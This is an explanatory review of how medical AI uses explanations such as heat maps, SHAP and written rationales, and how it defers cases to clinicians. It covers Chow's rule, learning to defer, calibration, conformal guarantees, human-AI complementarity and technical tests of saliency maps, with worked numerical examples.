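# Explanations and Deferral to Clinicians in Medical AI: Methods and Evidence on Trust and Safety

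## What explanations and deferral are, and why medical AI uses them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) includes models that take a patient's data, such as an X-ray or blood results, and suggest a diagnosis or treatment. These models make mistakes, and a doctor usually cannot spot the mistakes by inspecting the model, because many of the most accurate models are neural networks, which have a great many numerical settings and no readable rules. Developers commonly respond by adding explanations or deferral. An explanation appears with each prediction and is meant to tell the clinician why the model made it. With deferral, the system passes some cases to a clinician instead of giving a final answer.

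Oxipit's chest X-ray software uses both explanations and deferral. The company was founded in Lithuania in 2017 and, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page, has been part of the imaging company Sectra since April 2026. Its product ChestEye detects 75 kinds of finding. According to *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, ChestEye returns an automatic report with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks where the findings lie. A radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) can check the report against the marked image. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit's other product, ChestLink, writes the report itself if ChestEye finds none of the 75 abnormalities, and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist. Oxipit's own *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* adds that ChestLink forwards an image on the slightest suspicion, and that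 most of the patients in those images will turn out to be healthy.

The heat map helps a person check the software as she looks at every image. ChestLink processes some images that nobody looks at, so safety depends on which ones those are.

The argument for letting software clear images is mainly that it would reduce radiologists' workload. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. UK rules still require a human to sign each report, so hospitals there cannot yet use such a system on its own. Explanations are meant to address a different problem, which is that doctors cannot easily see how a model reached its answer. *Evaluating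 Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that older models used features that developers had picked by hand, which made them easy to follow but limited what they could do. Neural networks are more accurate but harder to follow. An explanation should let a doctor compare the model's reasons with her own judgement, in the hope that she will reject the advice when those reasons look wrong.

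### Kinds of explanation

Lago and colleagues separate explanations that developers build into the model from those that a separate method produces afterwards. An *interpretable model* has a built-in explanation because it is simple enough for a clinician to read its workings directly. One example is CURB-65, a bedside score doctors use to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor can redo the sum, and if she doubts the urea result, she knows which point to take away. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe how the model works, but the model can still be wrong about the patient.

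The other kinds usually accompany opaque models, and when a separate method makes them after the prediction the field calls them *post hoc explanations*.

A *heat map*, or saliency map, is meant to mark the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which computes how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel and colours the image to match. The map shows the clinician where the model was sensitive, but not what it detected there. A red patch over the base of the left lung could reflect fluid, a rib or the edge of a drain. Colours also differ in meaning between products. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* examines a commercial system in which red stands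 for a high confidence score and blue for a low one, so a doctor who reads red as "most influential" misreads the display.

*Feature attribution* does a similar job for tables of data. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) at 30%, compared with 8% for the average patient. SHAP, the best-known method, divides the 22-point gap among the inputs: perhaps 12 for a high lactate level in the blood, 6 for a fast heart rate and 4 for age. These numbers explain the model's output rather than what is making the patient ill, so lowering the lactate may not lower the real risk by 12 points.

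Some systems explain a result by pointing to *similar past cases*. Nicolson and colleagues worked with a model that estimates the age of a foetus by comparing parts of its ultrasound image with parts of training images. The clinician sees that this foetus resembles one known to be 30 weeks old, which is close to how she might reason herself. She can judge the resemblance, though the model may compare features she would not choose. A related method, the counterfactual, looks for the smallest change to an image that would reverse the result. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* notes that each family of methods answers a different question about the model, although people often treat them as one toolkit.

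Language models have added a new kind of explanation, the *written rationale*. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a model that passes uncertain cases to a clinician with a short text giving the main reasons for and against a disorder. The text reads like a colleague's note, and the clinician can check each reason against the patient's record. However, the text is not guaranteed to describe the computation that led to the prediction.

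### Deferral, and three things people confuse with it

*Selective prediction*, the simplest form of deferral, sends a case to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Learning to defer* also takes the person into account. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) defines it as a setup in which a separate component, the rejector, learns whether the model or the human expert should answer each case, so as to keep the combined burden of errors and expert time low. The paper adds a third option, in which the expert receives the case together with the model's advice.

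*Sorting a worklist* by urgency looks similar but carries a different risk. The US rule on triage software, reprinted by FindLaw, covers devices that alert clinicians to urgent images without removing any case from the reading queue. One such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags possible fluid or air around the lungs, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, and a radiologist still reads every image. If the triage software misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits longer, whereas if ChestLink misses one, the patient gets a normal report.

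With a *second reader*, the software and the clinician both read every case, whereas deferral divides the cases between them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes one example, ChestEye Quality, which is another version of Oxipit's software. It analyses the X-ray, extracts the findings from the radiologist's completed report, and looks for discrepancies that might mean a missed finding.

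*Alerts* differ from deferrals in what happens when a clinician ignores them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews one hospital system in which software linked to the patient record warns of possible sepsis. The clinician is already caring for the patient and may dismiss the warning, in which case the patient gets the usual care. If a clinician ignores a deferral, the case gets no answer from anyone.

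### Sensitivity, specificity, coverage and calibration

Take 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show disease. That share lies within the range of 1% to 20% that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives for chest X-rays. A system like ChestLink clears the images it rates as safely normal and passes on the rest. The counts are invented:

| | Disease present | No disease | Total |
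|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports "normal" | 1 | 450 | 451 |
| Software passes to radiologist | 99 | 450 | 549 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased images that the software catches, here by not clearing them. It catches 99 of 100, or 99%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy images that it identifies as healthy, which is 450 of 900, or 50%. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that it settles without a radiologist, which is 451 of 1,000, or about 45%. If the hospital sets a stricter threshold and the software clears only 250 images, all of them healthy, sensitivity rises to 100%, but specificity falls to 28% and coverage to 25%, and radiologists must read 750 images instead of 549. Nash and colleagues would prioritise sensitivity when no human checks the result, but they warn that many false positives can bias the radiologist and lead to needless tests.

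The 99% describes only the software, but a patient depends on the software and the radiologist together. If the radiologist misses 5 of the 99 diseased images that reach her, the system finds 94. The software's record on the cases it settles, 450 right out of 451, also overstates how well it performs. Because disease is rare, clearing 451 images at random would be right about 90% of the time.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Suppose the software gives 200 of the passed images a 20% chance of disease each. If about 40 of them show disease, it is well calibrated on that group; if 80 do, it understates the risk. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) notes that deferral methods take such a probability as input and decide whether to act on it. A threshold of "clear the image below 0.5%" therefore protects patients only if images given a 0.5% chance of disease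 show it about 0.5% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because software that gave all 1,000 images a 10% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help in choosing which to clear.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a clinician's attitude towards the model, which researchers measure by asking how willing she is to depend on it. *Reliance* is behaviour, the extent to which her decision follows the model's advice. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish the two and measure reliance partly by the "weight of advice". If a sonographer first estimates a foetus's gestational age at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 210, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight does not measure whether following the advice was wise.

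That requires knowing who was right. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means following the model's advice when it is wrong; *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. (For estimates like foetal age, where nobody is exactly right, Nicolson and colleagues ask whether the model came closer than the clinician.) Suppose the clinician and the model at first disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the model is right on 60 of them. In each cell of the table, the first number applies if the clinician follows the model half the time, and the second if her trust grows and she follows it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

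| | Model right (60 cases) | Model wrong (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | Appropriate reliance: 30, then 48 | Over-reliance: 20, then 32 |
| Advice not followed | Under-reliance: 30, then 12 | Appropriate rejection: 20, then 8 |

Her correct decisions rise from 50 to 56, so the extra trust helps on average. But it also leads to wrong diagnoses for 12 more patients whom she had initially diagnosed correctly. Whether more trust helps on average depends entirely on how often the model is right when the two disagree. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right and *f* the share in which she follows it, her share of correct decisions is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Raising *f* increases this share when *p* is above one half and reduces it when *p* is below one half.

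Suppose a clinician follows the model on 48 of the 60 cases where it is right and on only 8 of the 40 where it is wrong. She gets 80 cases right, compared with 60 for someone who always follows the model and 40 for someone who never does. Her advantage comes from telling good advice from bad, and an explanation that raised her trust without helping her do that would move her from the first set of numbers in the table to the second. Strong and colleagues therefore argue that designers should aim for trust that matches the model's competence, rather than simply for more trust.

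### What each kind of evidence can show

*Theory* can prove that a deferral rule has the lowest expected loss under stated assumptions, for example that the designer knows how often the clinician errs on each type of case. The proof does not show whether real radiologists fit those assumptions.

*Technical tests* examine the explanation itself. Lago and colleagues propose four criteria: consistency (similar images should get similar explanations), plausibility (the heat map should fall where an expert sees disease), fidelity (the explanation should match what the model computed) and usefulness (the clinician should do better with it). Researchers can test the first three without having clinicians use the system. These three are surprisingly independent of one another. For example, a heat map might look plausible because it covers the diseased part of a lung, but lack fidelity because the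 model was responding to a marker at the edge of the film.

*Simulations on past cases* replay recorded decisions. Sun and colleagues, for instance, used chest X-rays that radiologists had already read with and without AI help, and calculated how accurate the combined answers would have been under different ways of routing the cases. This method is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. Its weakness is that it assumes clinicians behave after a deferral just as they would if there were no AI, an assumption that *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) singles out for testing. Past readings cannot test this assumption because those radiologists were never told that a model had deferred a case.

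A *reader study* is an experiment in which clinicians judge prepared cases with and without the model's help. In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians worked first alone, then with the model's predictions, then with both predictions and explanations. This design separates the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, although participants have also had practice by the last stage. Reader studies provide the most direct evidence on reliance because the researchers know the right answers and can count how often clinicians follow bad advice. But no patient's care depends on the answers, and Strong and colleagues point out that better detection may not improve health if staffing, referral thresholds and access to treatment stay the same.

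*Trials* assign real patients or clinics to care with or without the system, at random in the strongest designs, so they can measure patient outcomes. They usually test a whole package. If a heat map, a risk score and staff training are introduced together, the trial cannot separate their effects. Detecting a rare harm may also take a very large number of patients.

*Observation of systems in use* captures ordinary work, including how often staff dismiss an alert, but without a fair comparison group it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Deferral can also make errors harder to find. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by having radiologists compare readings, but Nash and colleagues note that this check disappears for images that no radiologist reads. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the images the software has cleared. Without a check like this,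 a missed tumour could go unnoticed for a long time.

Surveys and interviews are well suited to studying trust as an attitude and what clinicians want from a system, but they are poor evidence of how clinicians act when a prediction is wrong. Strong and colleagues recommend that evaluations collect trust ratings, record whether clinicians followed or overrode the advice, and compare both with whether the model was right.

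## The theory of when a model should pass a case to a clinician

### Chow's rule

A system that defers needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass on. The oldest comes from C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers that may decline to answer in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and a fixed loss *c* to a referral. If *m* is the probability that the model's top diagnosis for a particular patient is right, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − *m*, the chance of error, and referring the patient to a clinician has a loss of *c*. The model should therefore refer the patient when 1 − *m* is greater than *c*. Applying this rule to every patient gives the lowest total expected loss.

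*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two diagnoses and *c* = 0.2. The model reports disease when the probability of disease is above 80%, reports no disease when it is below 20%, and defers in between. Within each range, the exact probability doesn't change the report, so 88% and 96% both lead to a report of disease. If *c* is above one half, the model never defers, because the more likely of two diagnoses always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

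Medical errors are rarely all equally bad. Suppose missing a disease is as bad as making 200 referrals, and clinicians always find the disease in referred patients who have it. Clearing an image with a probability *p* of disease is then as bad, on average, as making 200*p* referrals, so the software should clear only images where *p* is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The burden of a referral can also differ between patients, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows, perhaps because a radiologist's time is scarcer at night. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice.

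### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, however good the clinician is at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but often errs on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is worse than the model at recognising these melanomas, the patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proposed *learning to defer* as the alternative.

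The derivation needs two more quantities: *h*, the probability that the clinician is right about this patient, and *t*, the loss from using her time, measured in the same units as an error. Deferring now has an expected loss of (1 − *h*) + *t*, while letting the model answer still has an expected loss of 1 − *m*. Deferring is better when *h* − *t* is greater than *m*, that is, when the clinician's probability of being right exceeds the model's by more than *t*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the rule for *t* = 0 and note that a term for the clinician's time is easy to add.

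If the clinician had the same error rate on every case, (1 − *h*) + *t* would be constant and the rule would reduce to Chow's, with that constant as *c*, as Madras and colleagues prove. A hospital that sets *c* from the price of a radiologist's time alone therefore in effect assumes that the radiologist never errs.

Some hospitals may find it easier to limit the number of referrals than to set a penalty for each one. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, derive the best policy under such a limit. The system estimates how much each case would gain from human input and refers those with the largest gains until it reaches the limit.

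### How a deferral option is trained

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its settings in small steps that lower a measure of loss. A count of the team's errors makes a poor measure because a small step usually leaves the count unchanged, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute. They give the network an extra output, "defer", alongside the possible diagnoses. Each training case consists of the image, the true diagnosis and a clinician's diagnosis. Training raises the score of the true diagnosis on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" when the clinician was right. The scores are shares of a fixed total, so raising one leaves less for the others. In use, the system chooses the option with the highest score.

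Suppose 70% of images of a certain kind show disease. If the clinician is right on 80% of all such images, the formulas in the paper's proof give shares of 39% for "disease", 17% for "no disease" and 44% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to her. If she is right on only 60%, the shares become 44%, 19% and 37%, and the model reports disease. Both results agree with the rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any pattern.

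A developer could instead train the diagnostic model first, estimate the clinician's accuracy separately, and compare it with the model's. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example where this fails. The clinician is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the model can only use a straight line to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A model trained to cover both groups can't separate sick from healthy in either. If the developer trains the classifier and the deferral option together, the clinician takes the larger group and the model can fit its line to the smaller one. The benefit of joint training should shrink as models become more flexible and data more plentiful.

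### A worked example

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a model and a clinician each judge 1,000 cases, grouped into three bands by the model's confidence.

| | High confidence | Middle | Low | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 700 | 200 | 100 | |
| Model alone | 98%: 686 | 85%: 170 | 60%: 60 | 916 |
| Clinician alone | 94%: 658 | 90%: 180 | 80%: 80 | 918 |
| Deferring the lower two bands | 686 | 180 | 80 | 946 |

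Although the model and the clinician are almost equally accurate overall, dividing the cases between them gives 28 more correct answers than the better of the two would give alone. The model's chances of error in the three bands are 2%, 15% and 40%, so Chow's rule with any *c* between 0.02 and 0.15 defers the cases in the 15% and 40% bands.

Referring the low band gains 20 right answers from 100 readings, while referring the middle band gains 10 from 200. If the hospital counts each reading as equivalent to 0.08 of an error, the clinician's 5-point advantage in the middle band no longer justifies her time, and learning to defer sends her only the low band. The team then gets 936 cases right with a third of the referrals.

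Now suppose clinicians are right on only 50% of the low band, because those images are hard for everyone. Chow's rule, with the same *c*, still defers both bands and gets 686 + 180 + 50 = 916 correct, no better than the model alone. Learning to defer leaves the low band with the model, which is right on 60% of it, and gets 926 correct.

These totals also assume that clinicians read deferred cases as accurately as any others. If they were less accurate on deferred cases, at 85% in the middle band and 65% in the low one, the team would get 686 + 170 + 65 = 921 cases right under the original figures. Most of the gain would disappear, and referring the 200 middle-band cases would not improve accuracy, since the model would have been right just as often. A later section covers experiments on whether clinicians' accuracy really changes in this way, along with CoDoC, a deferral system for medical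 images.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The bands depend on a measure of confidence, which usually comes from the *softmax*, the last step of most diagnostic networks. It converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The calculation does not ensure that these numbers are calibrated, although they look like probabilities.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If ten networks give similar scores for an image, the system treats the case as certain, and if they disagree, it defers to a clinician. Disagreement can reveal cases where the answer depends on chance differences in training. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because all ten networks may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

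*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared such methods on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. The ensemble was best at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, but at the standard threshold it recognised only 49% of the eyes with glaucoma. Nearly all the uncertainty estimates were close to zero, which Wundram and Baumgartner interpreted as overconfidence. With softmax scores, accuracy on the remaining images rose as the system deferred more cases, as it should. Accuracy fell with Monte Carlo dropout, another common technique, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer varies. This means that dropout was deferring the wrong images.

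Two networks with a trained "defer" output also did poorly. Accuracy on the images they kept began to fall once one deferred more than about 15% of cases and the other more than about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. But neither network learned from clinicians' decisions, and both were trained with a fixed penalty for deferring, so the result is stronger evidence against that training technique than against comparing model and clinician.

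*Conformal prediction* does come with a guarantee. Developers keep some cases with known diagnoses out of training. They score each one by how badly the model's output fits the true diagnosis, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that diagnosis, and find the threshold that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is under the threshold. If the list has one entry, the system can report it, and if it contains both "disease" and "no disease", the case goes to a clinician.

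*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. Conformal researchers call this figure coverage, which is different from the share of cases a model decides itself. The guarantee requires new patients to be statistically similar to the set-aside ones, in the sense that shuffling the order of the cases would make no difference.

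A guarantee that holds only on average over all patients offers little assurance for deferral. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a method guarantees that its output includes the true one for 90% of patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 600 get a single diagnosis and 400 get a list with both. The lists with both always contain the true diagnosis, so all 100 errors that the guarantee permits can fall among the 600 patients whom no clinician sees. One in six of them would then get a wrong report even though the guarantee held. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that a method can meet its average guarantee perfectly and still rank cases by uncertainty in an arbitrary order, and deferral depends on that ranking. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that an average guarantee also need not hold for any particular group of patients.

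### Confident mistakes and new patients

Suppose the model in the worked example gives the same answers but assigns high confidence to the 40 low-band cases it gets wrong. It still gets 916 cases right on its own. Those 40 cases move to the top band, which now has 740 cases and 54 errors. The low band keeps 60 cases, all of which the model would have got right, but the clinician, at 80% accuracy, gets only 48 of them right. The team gets 686 + 180 + 48 = 914 cases right, fewer than either the model or the clinician alone.

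A stricter threshold would catch those 40 patients only if the system deferred the whole top band, which would leave the clinician reading every case. A trained "defer" output might catch some of them, because it depends on the image itself and could recognize a type of image on which the model is often wrong. It can do this only for types of error that were present in the training data.

The mildest problem new patients can cause is a shift in the mix of easy and hard cases, while accuracy within each band stays the same. If a specialist hospital has 400, 300 and 300 cases in the three bands, the same rule still works, and the team gets 902 right compared with 886 for the clinician alone. But the hospital has to find time for 600 referrals instead of 300.

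A conformal guarantee can fail when a disease becomes more or less common. Suppose the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of diseased ones. The average is 90% when 10% of patients have the disease, but drops to 80% when 30% do, even with the same model. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the test set had a different mix of diagnoses, and when the images came from a different setting. It proposes collecting new cases with known diagnoses at each site and recalculating the threshold. If only the kind of patient has changed, and not the link between image and disease, developers can instead reweight the old cases to resemble the new population. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), this restores the average guarantee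 but does not make the lists reliable for each kind of patient.

In the worst case, a model does not work at all on new images. Wundram and Baumgartner tested their networks on photographs from a camera not used for the training data. None of the networks classified the photographs acceptably, so the researchers did not measure deferral on them. Deferral cannot help much in that situation unless the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and a hospital would need to check a sample of local cases to find out whether it does.

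### When a team beats both of its members

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines *complementarity* as a team loss lower than both the human's loss and the AI's loss. With deferral, the team beats the model exactly when the clinician is right more often than the model on the deferred cases, and it beats the clinician exactly when the model is right more often than she is on the cases it keeps. Complementarity requires both conditions, and neither depends on who is better overall. Both hold in the original example, where the clinician gets 260 of the 300 deferred cases right and the model would have got 230, while on the other 700 the model gets 686 right and she would have got 658.

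Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a corresponding result for yes-or-no diagnoses in which someone combines the human's and the model's judgements. If the final answer always follows the human and the model when they agree, the team beats both members if and only if, when they disagree, the final answer is right more than half the time whichever of them it follows. If clinicians sometimes reject an answer they share with the model, good corrections must also outnumber bad ones by more than the net number of correct shared answers given up.

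The paper checks these conditions on seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. In three of them, clinicians with AI help did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of the other four, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time, a simulated AI 80%, and the radiologists with its help 77%. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer 440 times, of which 202 were right and 238 wrong. These counts suggest that they overruled the AI readily but often on the wrong cases, rather than falling into what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Clinicians in the remaining three datasets also kept their own answer in most disagreements.

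Deferral limits accuracy in a way that combined judgement does not, because each case gets either the model's answer or the clinician's. Pugnana and colleagues show this with four possible diagnoses, each corresponding to one combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model receives only the first fact, perhaps from vital signs, and the clinician learns only the second, from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two candidates and is right half the time. No deferral rule can be right more often than that, whereas someone with both facts would always be right.

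That seems to favour sending the model's advice along with the deferred case, but advice can also make the doctor's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on test results she has already considered, so she counts those results twice. If the overlap is small, advice still helps her. If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a strong enough AI makes up for the double counting. If it is large, the best choice is always either the doctor alone or the AI alone.

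### Errors that coincide

No deferral rule can get a case right when the model and the clinician are both wrong about it, so the number of shared errors limits how many cases any rule can get right. In the original example, if errors within each band were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 of the 1,000 cases, and a perfect rule could get about 988 right. If their errors overlapped as much as possible within each band, both would be wrong on 54 cases, and a perfect rule could get 946 right, the same number as the simple rule.

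*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record a diagnosis without help, the model works from the same information, and reviewers compare both with the correct diagnosis. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 8.0%, the model alone on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. That overlap is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent.

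There are good reasons to expect such overlap. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a language model trained on medical text written by people may have picked up their habits of thought. The clinician and the model can also influence each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

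Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected from independence. This seems too blunt a test for deferral. In the worked example, errors are independent within each band, but total shared errors are still about 1.7 times the expected number because both parties do worse on the hard cases. A hospital using this test would reject the pair even though deferral gains 28 right answers. Amoei and colleagues also recommend breaking the counts down by type of case, which would help. The audit also needs many cases. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

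*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what a person can safely gain from an AI of unknown quality when both make numerical predictions. If their errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's prediction has at least a known minimum positive covariance with the truth, the two predictions can be combined in a way that is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when γ < δ*s*, where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and *s* is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise. The guarantee therefore allows very little positive covariance between the errors when an expert's predictions contain little noise. In forecasting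 and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Those data do not show whether the same is true of doctors and diagnostic models.

### What the rules need to know about clinicians

Chow's rule needs only cases with known diagnoses, to check the model's probabilities, and a penalty for each referral. Learning to defer also needs the clinician's own decision on each case. The true diagnosis must come from a source other than that clinician, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. If the hospital treats the clinician's report as the true diagnosis, she will appear never to make mistakes, and the system will defer far too often.

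A hospital may also have too little data to tell whether the clinician is more accurate than the model. In the worked example, the clinician is right in 90% of middle-band cases and the model in 85%. With 200 cases, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 percentage points either way if the two err independently, so the hospital could not be sure that the clinician's advantage exists. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people because, they argue, decision-makers share tendencies. Pooling provides more data, but it describes an average clinician, and the one on duty may have different weaknesses.

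*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) offers a compromise for systems that combine human and model answers. The method groups the people in the training data by their patterns of error and builds a model for each group. A new user labels a small set of cases with known answers, and the system assigns her to the group she most resembles. It pairs her with the model only if the model does better than she does on those cases.

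Even data on the right clinician can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper replaces *h* in the deferral rule with a time-varying value that a network estimates from the clinician's recent record. This approach did better than ordinary learning to defer, though only in tests with simulated experts.

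Once deployed, such a system can learn whether the clinician was right only on cases that it deferred to her and that someone has since verified. It can't learn how she would have done on the cases the model kept, so if she became better than the model at some of those, the system would still not defer them to her. The random checks of cleared images that Nash and colleagues propose would also supply this missing information.

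## Technical tests of whether explanations describe the model

A hospital can use a model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a clinician, but a confidence score gives the clinician nothing to check. An explanation might give them something to check, if it describes what the model computed. Technical tests assess whether it does, and they are easier to follow after seeing how the two best-known explanation methods work, Grad-CAM for images and SHAP for tabular data.

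### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which search an image for many small patterns learned in training. The method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the last layer of the network that still records where each pattern appears. This layer contains a stack of small grids, and each grid holds the strength of one pattern in each part of the image. For a chosen diagnosis, the software then takes these steps:

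1. For every cell in every grid, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
2. Average these amounts over each grid. The average is the grid's weight, α.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the result over the image and colour it.

The map is max(0, Σ α*A*), where *A* is a grid, α is its weight, and the sum runs over all the grids. Suppose only two grids affect the score for pneumonia, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4. In a cell where their values are 3 and 1, the map shows 0.5 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.1. In a cell where their values are 0 and 2, the total is −0.8, so the map shows 0. The clinician therefore sees which areas counted as evidence for pneumonia, but not which counted against it.

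The map is also coarse. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a network whose final grids had 10 × 10 cells. Each cell covered a tenth of the X-ray's width, so a map at that resolution cannot outline a small nodule.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Take the patient from the first section whose estimated risk of sepsis was 30%, compared with an average of 8%. SHAP needs to know what the model would estimate with only some of the inputs. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. Suppose it gets these figures:

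| Inputs known | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Lactate | 17% |
| Heart rate | 11% |
| Age | 12% |
| Lactate and heart rate | 26% |
| Lactate and age | 21% |
| Heart rate and age | 15% |
| All three | 30% |

The three inputs can be added in six orders. Lactate adds 9 points in the three orders where it comes before heart rate and 15 points in the three where it comes after, so its average contribution is 12. Heart rate adds 3 points before lactate and 9 after, for an average of 6. Age adds 4 in every order. The average contributions always add up to the full gap, which here is 22 points.

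Lactate and heart rate together raise the estimate by 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP assigns half of this extra to each. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the numbers easy to misread. A doctor might take "heart rate: 6" to mean that the estimate would fall by 6 points without the heart rate, when it would actually fall by 9, from 30% to 21%. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods like SHAP identify which inputs influenced a prediction but not what association the model learned.

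### Tests of heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on everyday photographs and replaced its learned settings with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed the network's ability to classify, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed too. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a method that gives sharper pictures, hardly changed while the upper layers were random. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels so that the labels had no relation to the images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and some methods still produced maps much like those of a properly trained network. The maps that failed these tests mostly traced edges. On a chest X-ray, the edges belong to the ribs, lungs and heart, so such a map could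 look convincing whatever the model had learned.

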